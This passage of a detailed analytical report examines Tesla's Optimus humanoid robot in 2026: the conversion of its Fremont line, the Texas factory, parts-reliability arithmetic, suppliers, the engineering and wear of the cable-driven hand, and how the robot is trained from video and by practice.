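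If Tesla met Musk's dates, it would be producing robots in high volume before Atlas started regular work. Both are still plans, though, and Hyundai's is much more modest. Hyundai has named a first task, a plant and a year, and has allowed two more years before giving the robot harder tasks. In March, Musk gave dates for building robots but not for when they would do useful work.

Tesla could not credibly claim a lead in deployment that month. In January Musk had said that its factories were not using Optimus in any material way. When Diamandis asked at the summit how long it would be before robots were building robots, Musk did not mention Optimus. He said that Tesla employed about 150,000 people, two-thirds of them in its factories, and added, "We still have a lot of humans building things."

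Shipments and customer lists also don't show how many hours a robot works in a week, how often somebody has to step in, or how its pace compares with a person's. Without such figures, it is safer to say that Chinese companies had more robots in more workplaces than that each of their robots was doing more useful work.

### Hands and general ability

Musk probably meant "advanced" in the sense of capable, with better hands and better AI than any other robot, regardless of how many Tesla had made. His claim is easiest to defend on that reading. But in March, people outside Tesla had almost no evidence to judge it by, because the company had not unveiled Optimus 3. Teslarati relayed reports of one serving and moving around at Tesla's diner in Los Angeles, but a few videos would not be enough to rank it against other robots.

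Published specifications are not much help either. Boston Dynamics presented the production version of Atlas in January 2026. IT之家 lists 56 degrees of freedom, joints that can rotate fully, and a reach of up to 2.3 meters. Atlas can lift up to 50 kg and carry 30 kg continuously. It runs for about four hours on a charge and can then walk to a station and change its own battery. These figures describe a strong, mobile robot designed to work with little attention, but they don't show whether it can plug in a cable or pick up a small screw.

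The 56 degrees of freedom quoted for Atlas are not comparable with the 22 often quoted for Optimus, because the first figure covers a whole body and the second a single hand. Even between two hands, the count doesn't measure sense of touch, grip strength or how long the gears last. A simpler hand that works for a year could be worth far more to a factory than a complex one that breaks in a month. Tesla had already reportedly dropped its 2025 production target because of trouble with the hands.

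A convincing test would give several robots the same jobs and the same unfamiliar objects, with nobody operating them, and record how often each succeeded and how long it ran before something broke. Musk cited no such test and based his claim on not having seen a better demonstration.

In October, Lambert thought that Boston Dynamics and XPeng, a Chinese carmaker with its own humanoid, looked at least as far along as Tesla, and that every company in the field was struggling with hands, durability and AI. This is a journalist's judgment, and it would have to rest on the quality of the robots, since XPeng is not among the leading makers in any of the counts above. Still, Musk himself listed the same three problems as unsolved at Tesla that month. It is hard to see how a robot with all three could have been far beyond its rivals in March, unless the rivals were doing very badly.

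On the October earnings call, Musk argued that many rival demonstrations look impressive but only show robots running scripted routines that would not hold up in the real world. The warning is reasonable, because a dancing robot can repeat a fixed sequence on a floor its makers have chosen, and performance is one of the largest uses for humanoids today. The same caution applies to remote control, which Tesla itself relied on at its 2024 event. Boston Dynamics openly states that trainers in Georgia currently operate Atlas remotely while they teach it.

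Musk's claim in March was itself about demonstrations. If a polished video is poor evidence that a rival's robot works, then the lack of a better video is also poor evidence that Optimus 3 was ahead. Scripted robots can be useful, too. A warehouse might pay for a machine that moves the same boxes between the same two shelves for a whole shift, even though it is not very advanced.

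## April to July 2026: turning a car line into a robot line

Tesla had to stop building cars in this part of its Fremont factory before it could build Optimus 3 there. Musk announced the change on the January earnings call, saying it was time to end the Model S and Model X "with an honorable discharge" and telling anyone who wanted one to order it now, according to VectorShift's transcript. Mathews (2026), in *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI*, counted the decision among several "eye-popping surprises" for shareholders that day.

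The Model S and Model X had long left much of their production line's capacity unused. EVXL's *Tesla Builds Last Model S And Model X At Fremont* (2026) puts their combined deliveries in 2025 at fewer than 19,000, under a fifth of what the line could make. Electrek's estimate is higher, at roughly 30,000 a year, but that is still less than a third of capacity. Nobody outside Tesla can tell which estimate is right because the company reports the two models together with the Cybertruck, as electrive's *Final Tesla Model S rolls off the production line* (2026) points out.

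So Tesla gave up few sales to make room for the robot, perhaps 1% of its deliveries. EVXL conceded that Tesla could not keep such an underused line running indefinitely, but objected to it retiring its best-known cars for a product with no commercial record. Neither car has a direct successor. If Optimus fails, Tesla can't easily resume building them, because it has dismantled the line.

Tesla closed custom orders for the Model S and Model X at the end of March and ended regular production in early April. Workers then built a last run of 350 cars for invited customers, and the final Model S and Model X came off the line on 9 May. Musk had said in January that he expected the Fremont factory as a whole to employ more people over time.

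### The four-month plan

Model S and Model X production had not quite ended by the April earnings call, but an investor assumed it had and asked when Optimus production would start. In response, Musk explained what replacing a production line involves. The areas that make battery packs, motors and smaller parts finish their work before final assembly, where workers put the car together. Tesla was therefore dismantling the areas for cells, packs and motors first and final assembly last, according to Dolphin Research. Workers could remove equipment from the earlier areas while others were still building cars.

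Musk said dismantling the car line would take at least a few months. Tesla then had to install the new line, wiring and communications, and test the machines, which would take several more months. Done one after the other, the two jobs could easily have taken half a year, but Musk hoped to go from the last car to a working robot line in about four months. He called this "an insanely fast speed" in Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) and said he did not think any other company had ever done it.

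Musk's dates allowed even less time. In his opening remarks on the call he had said only "later this year", but he later said Tesla was assuming that production would start "somewhere around late July or August". The end of July was just under twelve weeks after the last cars, while four months would have run to 9 September. The dates fit better if the four months began in early April, when regular production ended.

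The investor had also asked how fast Tesla would be making robots by the end of 2026. "I don't know what the production rate of Optimus will be this year," Musk replied. He expected it to be quite slow, with "significant numbers" in 2027. In January he had told investors to expect significant volume around the end of 2026. Since then, the expected start of production had become several months earlier, but significant volume was now expected later. Electrek, which has often criticized Musk's forecasts for the robot, credited him with being more measured than usual.

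### A second factory in Texas

Tesla was already preparing a much larger factory in Texas for the next robot, Optimus 4. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) gives this second line a long-term design capacity of 10 million robots a year, ten times that of Fremont, or roughly one robot every three seconds. That would be more than five times Tesla's annual car production at its rate in the second quarter of 2026.

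Dolphin Research's *TSLA (2Q26 Trans)* (2026) put the 10 million in its headline, but on the July earnings call Musk called the number aspirational and said production was "insanely difficult to scale" (Tesla, 2026). An analyst on the call asked when Optimus 4 would go into production but immediately added a question about car computers, and Musk answered only the second question. His latest forecast for Optimus 4 was therefore still the one he gave in April, around summer 2027.

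In *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*, Zhou (2026) followed the building work through Joe Tegtmeyer's regular drone videos of the site. Construction began in earnest at the end of March, and workers put up the first main steel at the end of May. By 20 September, most of the main steel frame was standing and crews were pouring concrete on several floors, but the frame had not yet reached the building's northern edge.

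That left about nine months to finish the building and install enough machinery to start production by the summer of 2027. This seems feasible for a first section of the line, since Tesla had allowed itself about four months to replace the line at Fremont, although the Fremont building already existed. The schedule gives little indication of when Texas might approach 10 million robots a year. Zhou notes that Tesla has not announced when either factory will reach full capacity.

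Tesla started work on the Texas factory before Fremont had made any robots, which saves time. But Tesla risks learning from Fremont that it should have laid out the Texas factory differently, after changes have become expensive.

### Ten thousand parts

Musk expected the ramp to be slow even if the conversion finished on time. He explained in a January post, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reprinted, that the speed of a ramp is "inversely proportionate to how many new parts and steps there are".

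The figure of 10,000 parts comes from Musk's argument that the slowest part sets the pace for the whole line. In January it was a hypothetical number of things that need to go right, but by April he was speaking of "10,000 unique items" in the robot. The number is evidently round, and Tesla has not published a parts list.

A simple calculation shows why so many parts are a problem even when nearly all of them are fine. Suppose that, whenever workers are ready to build a robot, each of its 10,000 parts has a 99.99% chance of being available and good. Suppose also that whether one part is missing has no bearing on whether another is. The chance that all 10,000 are there is

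0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

so workers could complete only about 37% of the robots at the first attempt. A factory manager would normally be very pleased with a part that failed once in 10,000 times. But with 10,000 such parts, an average of one is missing or faulty for every robot.

More generally, if there are n parts and each has a small chance q of being missing or bad, the chance of a complete set is about e^(−nq). The result is very sensitive to q:

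| Chance that each part is available and good | Chance that all 10,000 are |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 99.99% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 90% |
| 99.9999% | 99% |

Improving every part from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the factory's share of complete sets from almost zero to more than a third. Another tenfold reduction in failures raises it to 90%, which leaves little to gain. This can produce an S-curve, in which engineers may solve problems steadily for months with hardly any increase in robot output before it rises quickly.

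The calculation also shows why the number of new parts matters more than the total. A product might have 10,000 parts of which only 2,000 are new, with established suppliers delivering the other 8,000 so reliably that they are practically never missing. If the new parts are each 99.99% reliable, the chance of a complete set is 0.9999^2,000, or about 82%. The odds are better in this example only because fewer parts are new.

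Factories can work around the problem by keeping stocks of parts. If a delivery of finger gears arrives three days late but the factory has a week's supply, the line keeps running. Workers can also set aside a robot with a faulty sensor and repair it later, provided the right part eventually arrives. Tesla had already accumulated robots without hands in 2025.

The assumption that parts fail independently is also wrong, because parts from the same supplier or shipment tend to be late together. If the 10,000 parts came in 100 equal shipments, each with a 99.99% chance of arriving complete and on time, the chance of having everything would be about 99%, but one late shipment would leave the factory short of 100 parts.

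In other respects the example understates Tesla's difficulty. A part from new tools at a new supplier may be far less than 99.99% reliable in its first months. The calculation also leaves out machine breakdowns, good parts assembled incorrectly, and faults that appear only when the finished robot starts to walk. So the 37% is not an estimate of Fremont's performance, but Musk is right that production of a robot with thousands of new parts can stall even if almost every supplier does well.

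### Who makes the parts

Musk's July claim that Optimus had no supply chain is an exaggeration if taken literally. Industrial robots have long used compact gears and precise motors, and Chinese companies had already shipped thousands of humanoids, so there were suppliers for such parts. The claim makes more sense if Musk meant that nobody was making Tesla-designed parts in the quantities it wanted.

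Some of this difficulty therefore comes from Tesla's choice to design its own parts. Musk said in January that the company had designed everything in the robot "from physics first principles". The prototype that walked on stage in 2022 used largely off-the-shelf actuators, and Tesla could have kept more off-the-shelf parts. Custom parts may well be lighter, and cheaper in large numbers, but Tesla has to wait until someone learns to make them.

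Musk said Tesla makes "a tremendous amount" of the robot in-house, but he didn't list which parts. Tesla designs the circuit boards and the specialized power electronics that control the current to the motors, but suppliers manufacture them. For Optimus 4, Musk expected Tesla to do much of the circuit-board work itself. This would make Tesla less dependent on suppliers but give it more manufacturing processes to get right.

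In July, an analyst asked whether suppliers were willing to invest alongside Tesla in making robot parts in the United States. Musk thanked chipmakers and the battery manufacturer Panasonic. Their components are important, but none of the companies he named makes fingers or joints. Karn Budhiraj, whom Sina Finance's *Full text* (2026) identifies as Tesla's vice president of supply chain, then said that suppliers were also investing in metal injection molding and flexible printed circuits for the robot, and that Tesla would make a part itself if it could not find a great partner.

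Both technologies suit a robot hand. Metal injection molding is a good way to make large numbers of small, complicated metal parts. A manufacturer mixes fine metal powder with a binder, presses the mixture into a mold, then removes the binder and heats the part until the powder fuses. A flexible printed circuit sits on a thin sheet of plastic that can bend, so it can carry signals across a moving joint where a rigid board would not fit. Budhiraj did not name suppliers for either.

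IT之家's *全球最先进机器人* (2026) relays a June report in the *Economic Daily News* that Tesla was working with two Taiwanese companies, Mirle Automation and Asia Optical. Mirle would supply complete joint modules and harmonic reducers, a compact type of gear. It has set up a joint venture with the Chinese manufacturer Kedali in Rayong, Thailand, to make reducers, actuators and other precision parts. The partners can use an existing Kedali plant, so the newspaper expected production to begin fairly quickly. Asia Optical would supply lenses for the robot's cameras. Tesla did not name either company on its July call, so these remain press reports.

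Even a familiar kind of part, such as a harmonic reducer, can hold up production. The reducer has a thin, flexible cup with teeth on the outside, which sits inside a rigid ring with teeth on the inside. An oval plug turns within the cup and presses the cup's teeth against the ring's at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, so the motor must turn 100 times to turn the joint once. This lets a small motor exert a lot of force with almost no play in the joint. But the cup has to flex millions of times without cracking, and its teeth have to be very accurate. If each robot needed only ten of these reducers, Fremont would use ten million a year at its design capacity.

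According to the same report, Asia Optical's new products would enter mass production in the second half of 2026 and in 2027. This fits a slow start at Fremont, since suppliers can make enough parts for the first few hundred robots before their own lines reach full speed. How quickly Tesla can increase production also depends on how quickly several suppliers increase theirs, which outsiders can't see. Zhou wrote in September that Tesla was also looking to China's supply chain for mass production.

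Materials are another constraint. EVXL points out that the small electric motors in the robot's joints depend on magnets containing heavy rare earths, whose export China has restricted since April 2025. A second motor supplier would not help much if both suppliers had to wait for the same magnets.

### The Model 3 comparison

Tesla's best-known production ramp was for the Model 3, its first mass-market car. Tesla had aimed to build 5,000 a week by December 2017 but, after what Musk called "production hell", reached that rate in the summer of 2018. It did not reach the 10,000 a week that Musk had wanted in 2018.

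The length of the whole ramp is more useful here than the delay of about half a year. Tesla handed over the first Model 3s in July 2017 and took roughly a year to reach 5,000 a week. If Optimus production started in August 2026 and ramped up at the same pace, it would reach 5,000 a week around the summer of 2027. That would be about a quarter of the Fremont line's design capacity and could reasonably be called high volume.

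Musk's March forecast therefore roughly amounted to a repeat of the Model 3 ramp. Yet in July he said Optimus would be harder to scale than any product Tesla had made. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he meant well below 5,000 a week by "high volume".

The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which suggest a slower ramp for Optimus. Tesla could buy many of the Model 3's parts from existing suppliers, and its Fremont workers had been building cars for years. Customers were also waiting for the Model 3, so Tesla had a strong reason to build as many as it could. With Optimus, it may prefer to limit output until the hands and the AI improve, as it reportedly did in 2025. A slow ramp would then be partly deliberate, and the Model 3's history could not predict it.

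On the other hand, a robot weighing about 70 kg needs far less material than a car. Its line doesn't need to stamp large body panels or paint a car body, two of the biggest operations in a car factory. Tesla has also built several more factories since 2018. These advantages might shorten the ramp once the parts are available, but they do little to speed up the supply of parts.

Electrek compared Optimus with the Cybertruck, which it said took more than a year to reach meaningful volume even though Tesla already knew how to make cars. That timing depends on what counts as meaningful volume, since Tesla was making 1,000 Cybertrucks a week within about half a year.

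### Late July: "soon"

Tesla reported its second-quarter results on 22 July, only days before the earliest date Musk had given in April. Tesla wrote that it had decommissioned the Model S and Model X lines and was installing the first lines for Optimus, "where we expect to start production soon". The update included photographs of the new equipment. On the call that afternoon, Musk also said "soon" and called the line "quite stunning to see".

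Elsewhere in the same update, Tesla wrote that it expected production "later this year". Axios' *Tesla's push into AI and robotics is proving costly* (2026) and PBS's report on the results both gave this timing. Musk had used the same phrase in April, so it did not necessarily mean a delay, but neither he nor the update repeated the late July or August dates.

Tesla had also changed its wording since the spring. In April it said it was installing the lines "in anticipation of volume production". In July it said it was doing so "in anticipation of production in 2026", adding the year but dropping the word "volume".

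The Fremont line still had the status "Construction". Tesla had already moved its Semi factory in Nevada and its new battery-storage factory in Texas to "Commissioning", and it also expected both to start production in 2026. To meet Musk's April dates, Tesla had a little under six weeks, until the end of August, to finish installing the Optimus line, test it and build a first robot, though a start "later this year" could come as late as 31 December.

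## August and September 2026: the first hundreds of robots and their hands

In August 2026 Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week at Fremont, up from a few dozen a week in the second quarter, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The site's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, published on 25 September, put the increase at roughly tenfold. According to Lambert, the spring robots came from small-batch testing. Managers wanted a continuous automated line that could make more than 1,000 robots a week by the end of the year, and about 20,000 a week eventually. Tesla had staffed the program with people from the old Model S and Model X line and dozens more from the Model Y.

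Tesla has not published its own counts. Gil (2026) wrote in *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week* that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The figures are also imprecise, since "several hundred" could mean 300 or 700. If the weekly numbers were 35 and 350, Tesla built about 450 robots from April to June and about 1,550 in August alone, which is more than press accounts report for all of 2025.

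Several hundred a week is surprising so soon after 22 July, when Tesla was still installing the line and expected to start production "soon". Workers may have been using some of the new stations before Tesla joined them into one automated line. The managers' year-end target of a continuous line suggests that they did not have one yet. If so, August's output falls somewhere between a trial build and the start of the permanent line.

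Tesla's December target requires much slower growth than it achieved over the summer. On the same assumed numbers, output doubled about every four weeks between mid-May and mid-August, and would have to double only about every thirteen weeks to reach 1,000 by the end of the year. But part of the earlier growth came from switching from small batches to a production line, which Tesla can do only once.

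### Where the robots went

Tesla kept the robots and used most of them for testing, training and collecting data. It put some to work in its own factories, in tightly controlled areas where people could supervise them closely. Those robots did specific jobs that staff had programmed and trained them to do. Tesla has not said how many robots worked in the factories or how much they did, so it is hard to tell whether this was much of an advance on the "basic tasks" Musk had described in January.

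Keeping such a young design in-house is sensible because the engineers who designed the robot can look at it the same day it breaks at Fremont. A breakdown in a customer's warehouse would require a repair visit and annoy the customer. The drawback is that nobody outside Tesla has had to decide whether the robot is worth buying.

Tesla does not plan to sell this build, according to Lambert's account of the report. The commercial version, which could be either Optimus 4 or a revised Optimus 3, must first meet stricter standards for durability and reliability. The August robots are therefore like the pre-production cars that a carmaker builds for its own tests, except that there were far more of them. If the assumed figures are right, Tesla built more robots that month than UBTech shipped in all of 2025.

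Gil describes Optimus 3 as lighter than its predecessor, with more cameras. But Musk mentioned a weight of 70 kg in July, and the third-party database lists version 2.5 at 55 kg, so at least one of the three weight claims is wrong.

### How a hand with motors in the forearm works

The muscles that bend a person's fingers work by pulling on tendons, and Tesla has been copying this arrangement for years. When Tesla showed its first prototypes in 2022, employees said the robot would have four fingers and a thumb with a tendon-like system (Fortune, 2022). Tesla has since developed a hand with motors in the forearm, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24's *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시* (2026).

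In a typical hand of this type, a motor in the forearm turns a spool, which winds in a thin cable. The cable runs across the wrist and through guides in the palm to a small pulley at a finger joint. As the cable shortens it turns the pulley, and the joint bends by

θ = Δx / r

where Δx is the length of cable that the motor winds in, r is the radius of the pulley, and θ is the angle in radians. With an 8 mm pulley, the motor has to wind in about 12.6 mm to bend the joint by 90 degrees. A cable can pull but not push, so a spring or a second cable has to straighten the finger again.

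The cable must also pull much harder than the fingertip presses. If the fingertip is 80 mm from the joint and the pulley has a radius of 8 mm, the cable must pull ten times as hard. Pressing down with the weight of a 1 kg bag of sugar therefore puts the equivalent of 10 kg on the cable.

Because the cables cross the wrist, each cable's path becomes a little longer or shorter when the wrist bends, which would open or close the fingers if the motors did nothing. The control software has to correct for this every time the wrist bends, and the correction depends on knowing exactly how long each cable is.

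### Counting to 22

Tesla's older hand had 11 degrees of freedom, and the one it presented in 2024 had 22. According to Tom's Hardware, the 22 consist of four joints in each of the five fingers and two at the wrist. The following count matches them to the joints of a human hand.

| Part of the hand | Independent movements | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Knuckles of the four fingers | Bend; swing sideways | 8 |
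| Middle joints of the four fingers | Bend | 4 |
| End joints of the four fingers | Bend | 4 |
| Thumb | Base moves in two directions; two further joints bend | 4 |
| Wrist | Tilts up and down; tilts from side to side | 2 |

This breakdown comes from the press, not Tesla. A hand could also have 22 degrees of freedom without counting the wrist, if the thumb had five and another folded the palm below the little finger.

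The difference affects how to interpret the figure of 25 actuators per arm, which often appears beside the 22. If all 22 are in the hand, the 25 can be explained as one motor for each, plus three to tilt the wrist and rotate the forearm. If two of the 22 are in the wrist, it is less clear what the remaining motors do. The 25 comes from descriptions of the patented design that Musk has said Optimus 3 will not use, so it is not a reliable specification for the robots Tesla built in August.

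The figure of 22 degrees of freedom for the new hand is only slightly more reliable. In October, images of what seemed to be Optimus 3 appeared in Tesla's Android app. In *特斯拉第三代人形机器人长啥样* (2026), the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 relayed the figure as a claim by the website Not a Tesla App, but cautioned that the pictures could not confirm the production version's specifications.

More degrees of freedom help a hand manage awkward objects. To turn a key, a person pinches it between the thumb and the side of the index finger, which requires sideways movement as well as bending. A hand that can only curl its fingers has to hold the key some other way or use a special tool. But each additional degree of freedom normally needs its own motor, cable and sensor, all of which can fail. The Singaporean company Sharpa chose the same number of degrees of freedom as Tesla, 22, for its human-sized hand, and all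 of them are powered. At the CES trade show in January, Sharpa's robot picked single cards from a deck and played card games with visitors.

### Why the motors are in the forearm

The motors are in the forearm mainly because it has several times the volume of the palm. A palm the size of a person's has little room for 20 geared motors, and motors small enough to fit would be weak. A hand without motors can also be slim enough to reach into a box or behind a bracket, which is useful for a robot meant to work in places built for people.

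Moving the finger motors from the hand to the forearm also brings their weight closer to the shoulder, so the robot can move its arm faster with the same shoulder motor. Suppose the finger motors weigh 750 g together and the robot holds its arm straight out. Moving them from 65 cm to 40 cm from the shoulder reduces the load they put on it by 38%. It also reduces their resistance to being swung around by 62%, because that resistance is proportional to the square of the distance.

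The drawbacks are long cables, which stretch and rub, and a forearm full of motors, which get hot. A motor holding an object in place does no mechanical work, but unless its gears lock, it still draws current, which turns into heat. The heat rises with the square of the current, so gripping twice as hard produces four times as much. DIGITIMES had already listed overheating joint motors among the previous robot's faults.

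Tesla could also have bought a finished hand. While production was paused in 2025, the company was testing samples from at least three suppliers of advanced robotic hands, according to DIGITIMES. It is unknown whether any of those parts ended up in Optimus 3.

### A month of grasping

Musk's worry about robots wearing out after a month is less alarming than it sounds, because a hand closes so many times in a month. A robot that picks something up every ten seconds over two eight-hour shifts closes its hand 5,760 times a day, which is about 170,000 times in 30 days and more than two million times in a year. Tesla has not published how many cycles the Optimus hand survives, but Gil reports, again from The Information's sources, that it is not durable enough for sustained use.

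The cables are an obvious weak point. On the same 8 mm pulley, a cable that has stretched by 1 mm leaves the joint about 7 degrees from the position the software calculates. This shifts a fingertip 80 mm from the joint by 1 cm, which is more than enough to miss a screw. The robot can measure and correct the error if it has a sensor at the joint itself, but not if its only sensor is at the motor.

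The cables are commonly made of strong plastic fibers or steel. Plastic fibers bend easily but slowly lengthen under load. Steel cables lengthen less, but repeated bending fatigues their wires, which break one after another. The strain in each wire is roughly its diameter divided by the diameter of whatever it bends around. For a wire 0.05 mm thick, that is about 0.3% on a pulley 16 mm across and 1% on a guide 5 mm across. Slimmer fingers have room only for smaller pulleys and guides, which put more strain on steel cables.

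Cables also lose force through friction wherever they slide around a bend. The force that arrives is

T_out = T_in × e^(−μφ)

where T_in is the motor's pull, μ is the coefficient of friction and φ is the total angle of the bends, in radians. With bends adding up to 180 degrees and a coefficient of 0.1, about 73% of the pull reaches the finger. If wear roughens the guides and the coefficient doubles, only 53% does. The hand would then grip about a quarter more weakly for the same motor current, and a robot that judged its grip by that current might start dropping things.

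Gears wear differently. As the tiny gear teeth in a finger wear down, a gap opens between them and the joint develops play. On a gear with a 4 mm radius at the base of a finger, a gap of 0.02 mm, thinner than most human hairs, lets the fingertip wobble by 0.4 mm.

A soft covering on the fingers molds itself to an object, which spreads the pressure and improves the grip, but it also tears more easily on rough edges. According to Lambert, Musk said on the October call that the fingers had to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear, and that robots can't heal as human skin does. Handling cardboard all day wears down a robot's fingertips, whereas human skin forms calluses and replaces its outer layer roughly every month or two.

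The touch sensors under that covering have been unreliable too. Tesla has developed a replaceable "sensing glove" that contains them, so a failed sensor can be replaced without changing the whole hand. It intends to include the glove in next year's model. This seems like a good solution, because the part that wears fastest can be replaced routinely, like a tire. But a new glove won't fix a stretched cable or a worn gear inside the hand.

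Small risks add up across a hand's cables, as they do in the supply of parts. If a robot's two hands contain 40 cables, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing within a month, there is a 33% chance that at least one will fail. For 95% of robots to get through the month with every cable intact, each cable's chance of failing would have to be below about 0.13%.

Short-lived hands could also slow the increase in production. Tesla wants at least 10,000 robots for its Optimus Academy, and robots that practise all day would wear their hands out quickly. If each needed two new hands a month, Tesla would have to make about 4,700 replacements a week, more than twice the 2,000 hands needed by a line building 1,000 new robots a week. If the hands lasted a year, replacements would fall to fewer than 400 a week, so making hands last longer is one of the better ways for Tesla to increase its supply.

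### Assembling the hands

According to Gil, equipment at several stations, including those that assembled hands and joints, did not always align parts precisely, so more robots needed repairs after they came off the line. Suppliers were also struggling to maintain quality at higher volumes.

Misalignment can shorten a hand's life as well as delay its assembly. Gears that sit slightly crooked touch along only part of each tooth, so that part carries the whole load and wears faster. A hand assembled this way might pass inspection and develop play some weeks later. If this has been happening at Fremont, part of the durability problem is a manufacturing fault. That would be good news for Tesla, because adjusting a machine is probably easier than designing a better hand.

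Each hand and forearm also contains more than 100 screws and other small parts that workers have to fit manually. At one minute per part, fitting 200 parts across both arms would take three hours and twenty minutes per robot. Tesla would need about 30 people working 40 hours a week to do this work for 350 robots a week, and nearly 1,700 for 20,000. That is a lot of people for one step, but not impossible for a company with around 100,000 factory workers.

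Assembly mistakes may be a bigger obstacle than wages. If workers fit each of the 200 parts in a robot's hands and forearms correctly 99.9% of the time, about 18% of robots will still have at least one badly fitted part, which somebody then has to find. Designers usually reduce such mistakes by combining several small parts into one or replacing screws with parts that snap together, but either change requires new tools and new durability tests. Musk's habit of changing parts after production has begun makes this testing harder, because engineers can't test a hand for a year if they redesign it every few months.

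### What Tesla said in October

Tesla confirmed the outline of the hardware problems a month after The Information's report. On the 21 October earnings call, an analyst asked which parts of the design were still changing. An Optimus engineer said the hand and the custom gears were among the hardest parts of the hardware, and that the gears' reliability was still a concern. Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue. Their answers make the report's account of the hands more credible, and perhaps its production figures too, though neither Musk nor the engineer confirmed those.

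Robot makers can buy good gears, but Tesla uses custom ones, according to the engineer. Standard gears are presumably too large, too heavy or too expensive for the joints Tesla has designed. Tesla therefore has to find out for itself how long its gears last, and there is no quick way to do this. Engineers can age a gear sooner by running it faster or under heavier loads than normal, but they still need to check that it fails in the same way as one in ordinary use.

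On the same call, executives were more encouraging about the rest of the robot, saying that the design of most of its electromechanical systems was gradually converging, according to 易. EVwire quotes a Tesla mechanical design engineer as saying that with Optimus 3 the team was "getting very close to the human functionality and form factor". 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), an account of the shareholder meeting on 3 December, reports that as the design matures, the cost of making the robot is approaching the cost Tesla expects for the Cybercab.

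The legs, torso and upper arms may well be nearly finished. Tesla has worked on them for five years, and their joints are large enough for sturdy motors and gears. A stable body design also lets suppliers invest in tools for those parts. But if the hand and forearm are harder than everything else combined, as Musk said in 2025, more than half the work could remain after the rest of the robot is finished.

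The research firm TrendForce, cited by iNews24, expects hands to account for 20% to 30% of a humanoid's hardware cost in the long run. At the low end of that range, each of the two hands would be 10% of the cost, so ten replacement hands would cost as much as all the hardware in a new robot. A customer who had to replace hands often could soon spend more on them than on the robot.

At the December meeting, Musk again said the difficulty was combining dexterity with durability. He said Tesla was designing its own production machinery, including gear-making methods that were more than ten times as efficient as existing ones and accurate to within microns, according to 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026). That accuracy would help with both play and uneven wear, but Musk did not claim that the gears already last long enough.

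Two days later Tesla's British branch posted a video of an Optimus hand fitting parts into a watch, adding a card to a house of cards and lifting a raspberry without crushing it. The post advertised an exhibition of the robot at Battersea Power Station in London. iNews24 presumes the footage is a concept video and notes that the hand's specifications are unknown. Even if the footage is real, picking up one raspberry tests touch and control, and doesn't show how well the fingers would work after a month of double shifts.

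## Teaching the robots tasks they were not programmed for

Engineers can program a factory robot to repeat one movement for years, but Musk wants people to be able to give Optimus a new job by asking for it or playing it a video. Tesla hopes to do this by training the robot. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, described the method on Tesla's July 2026 earnings call after an investor asked about data for Optimus.

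### From camera images to joint movements

Elluswamy's short description was "pixels in, controls out". Images from the robot's cameras go into a neural network, and commands for its joints come out. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose results depend on a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. In simplified form, the one in the robot is

a = f_w(o, g)

where o is what the cameras and joint sensors currently register, g is the request, w stands for the weights, and a is the next small movement of the joints. The robot's computer repeats the calculation many times a second.

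To move small metal brackets from a bin into the slots of a tray, a conventionally programmed robot uses separate pieces of software to find a bracket in the image, plan a path for the arm, and close the fingers. Engineers write and tune each piece. Tesla wants a single neural network to do all of this, an approach called end-to-end, so that engineers change what the robot does mainly by training it on different data. They no longer have to write rules for every shape of bracket, but when the robot drops one, they can't trace the error to a faulty rule.

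Tesla's driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), works in the same way, and the same team develops both. Elluswamy compared asking Optimus to do a job with typing an address into a car and pressing start, but the robot's task is harder. A car only has to control its direction and speed, while Optimus 3 has 37 joints as well as its new hands, according to 中新经纬's *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展！马斯克：两个月内放出交互视频* (2026). An instruction such as "tidy this bench" also defines the goal less precisely than an address does.

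### Learning from people

Tesla's factory workers supply much of the training data. TechSpot, citing Business Insider, reports that employees at Fremont record themselves doing routine manufacturing tasks while wearing helmets with several cameras, connected to a backpack. Tesla also planned to train Optimus in its Texas car factory. eWeek's *Tesla’s Robot Optimus Has a New Training Strategy* (2025) describes a rig with five cameras, which workers also used to record themselves folding T-shirts. Tesla previously relied on motion-capture suits and operators who controlled the robots remotely.

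With this change, Tesla gave up some precision to get much more data. When an operator steers a robot through the bracket job, the recording contains the exact command for every joint at every moment, which the network has to learn to produce. But each operator needs a robot, and the work is slow. A worker with a helmet can fill trays at normal speed for a whole shift. The video contains no joint commands, though, so software has to estimate how the worker's fingers moved and convert that into robot finger movements. The video also doesn't show how hard the worker squeezed.

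Elluswamy said this was one of the main reasons for giving Optimus a human form and human dexterity. A robot with a two-pronged gripper would have to hold the bracket differently from the worker in the video, so the more the robot's hand resembles a person's, the less the worker's movements have to be converted. This is a good argument, but the approach makes the AI depend on the hand, which is the hardest part of the hardware. If Tesla had to simplify the hand to make it last, the videos would become less useful.

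Tesla can also train on internet videos of people doing industrial jobs and housework. Thousands of people have filmed themselves picking up small metal objects, and a network can learn from these videos roughly how fingers close around such objects, even though probably nobody has uploaded a video of this particular bracket and tray. The videos vary in quality because hands often hide the object and the camera cuts away.

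A dedicated team then records a relatively small number of very good demonstrations. Tesla uses them for post-training, in which engineers refine a network that has already learned from a much larger and messier collection. For the brackets, the team might record a few hundred trays in which every part goes in the right way round. During training, software compares the movement the network proposes with the one in the recording, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error

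L(w) = average of ‖f_w(o, g) − a*‖²

where a* is the recorded movement. Tesla has not published its own formula, but this is a common way to train a robot to imitate.

A well-known weakness of imitation is that skilled people make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. If the robot's finger lands 5 mm off and tips the bracket onto its side, the cameras show a scene that is rare in the training data, and the robot's next movement may make things worse.

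### Learning by practice

Tesla therefore wants the robots to practise too, using reinforcement learning. Elluswamy said a robot would attempt a task, sometimes fail, and learn from both its successes and its failures, until it perhaps did the task better than a person. In the bracket job, the robot tries to fill the tray, a camera counts the brackets in the right slots, and software adjusts the weights according to that score. In the simplest textbook version, the adjustment is

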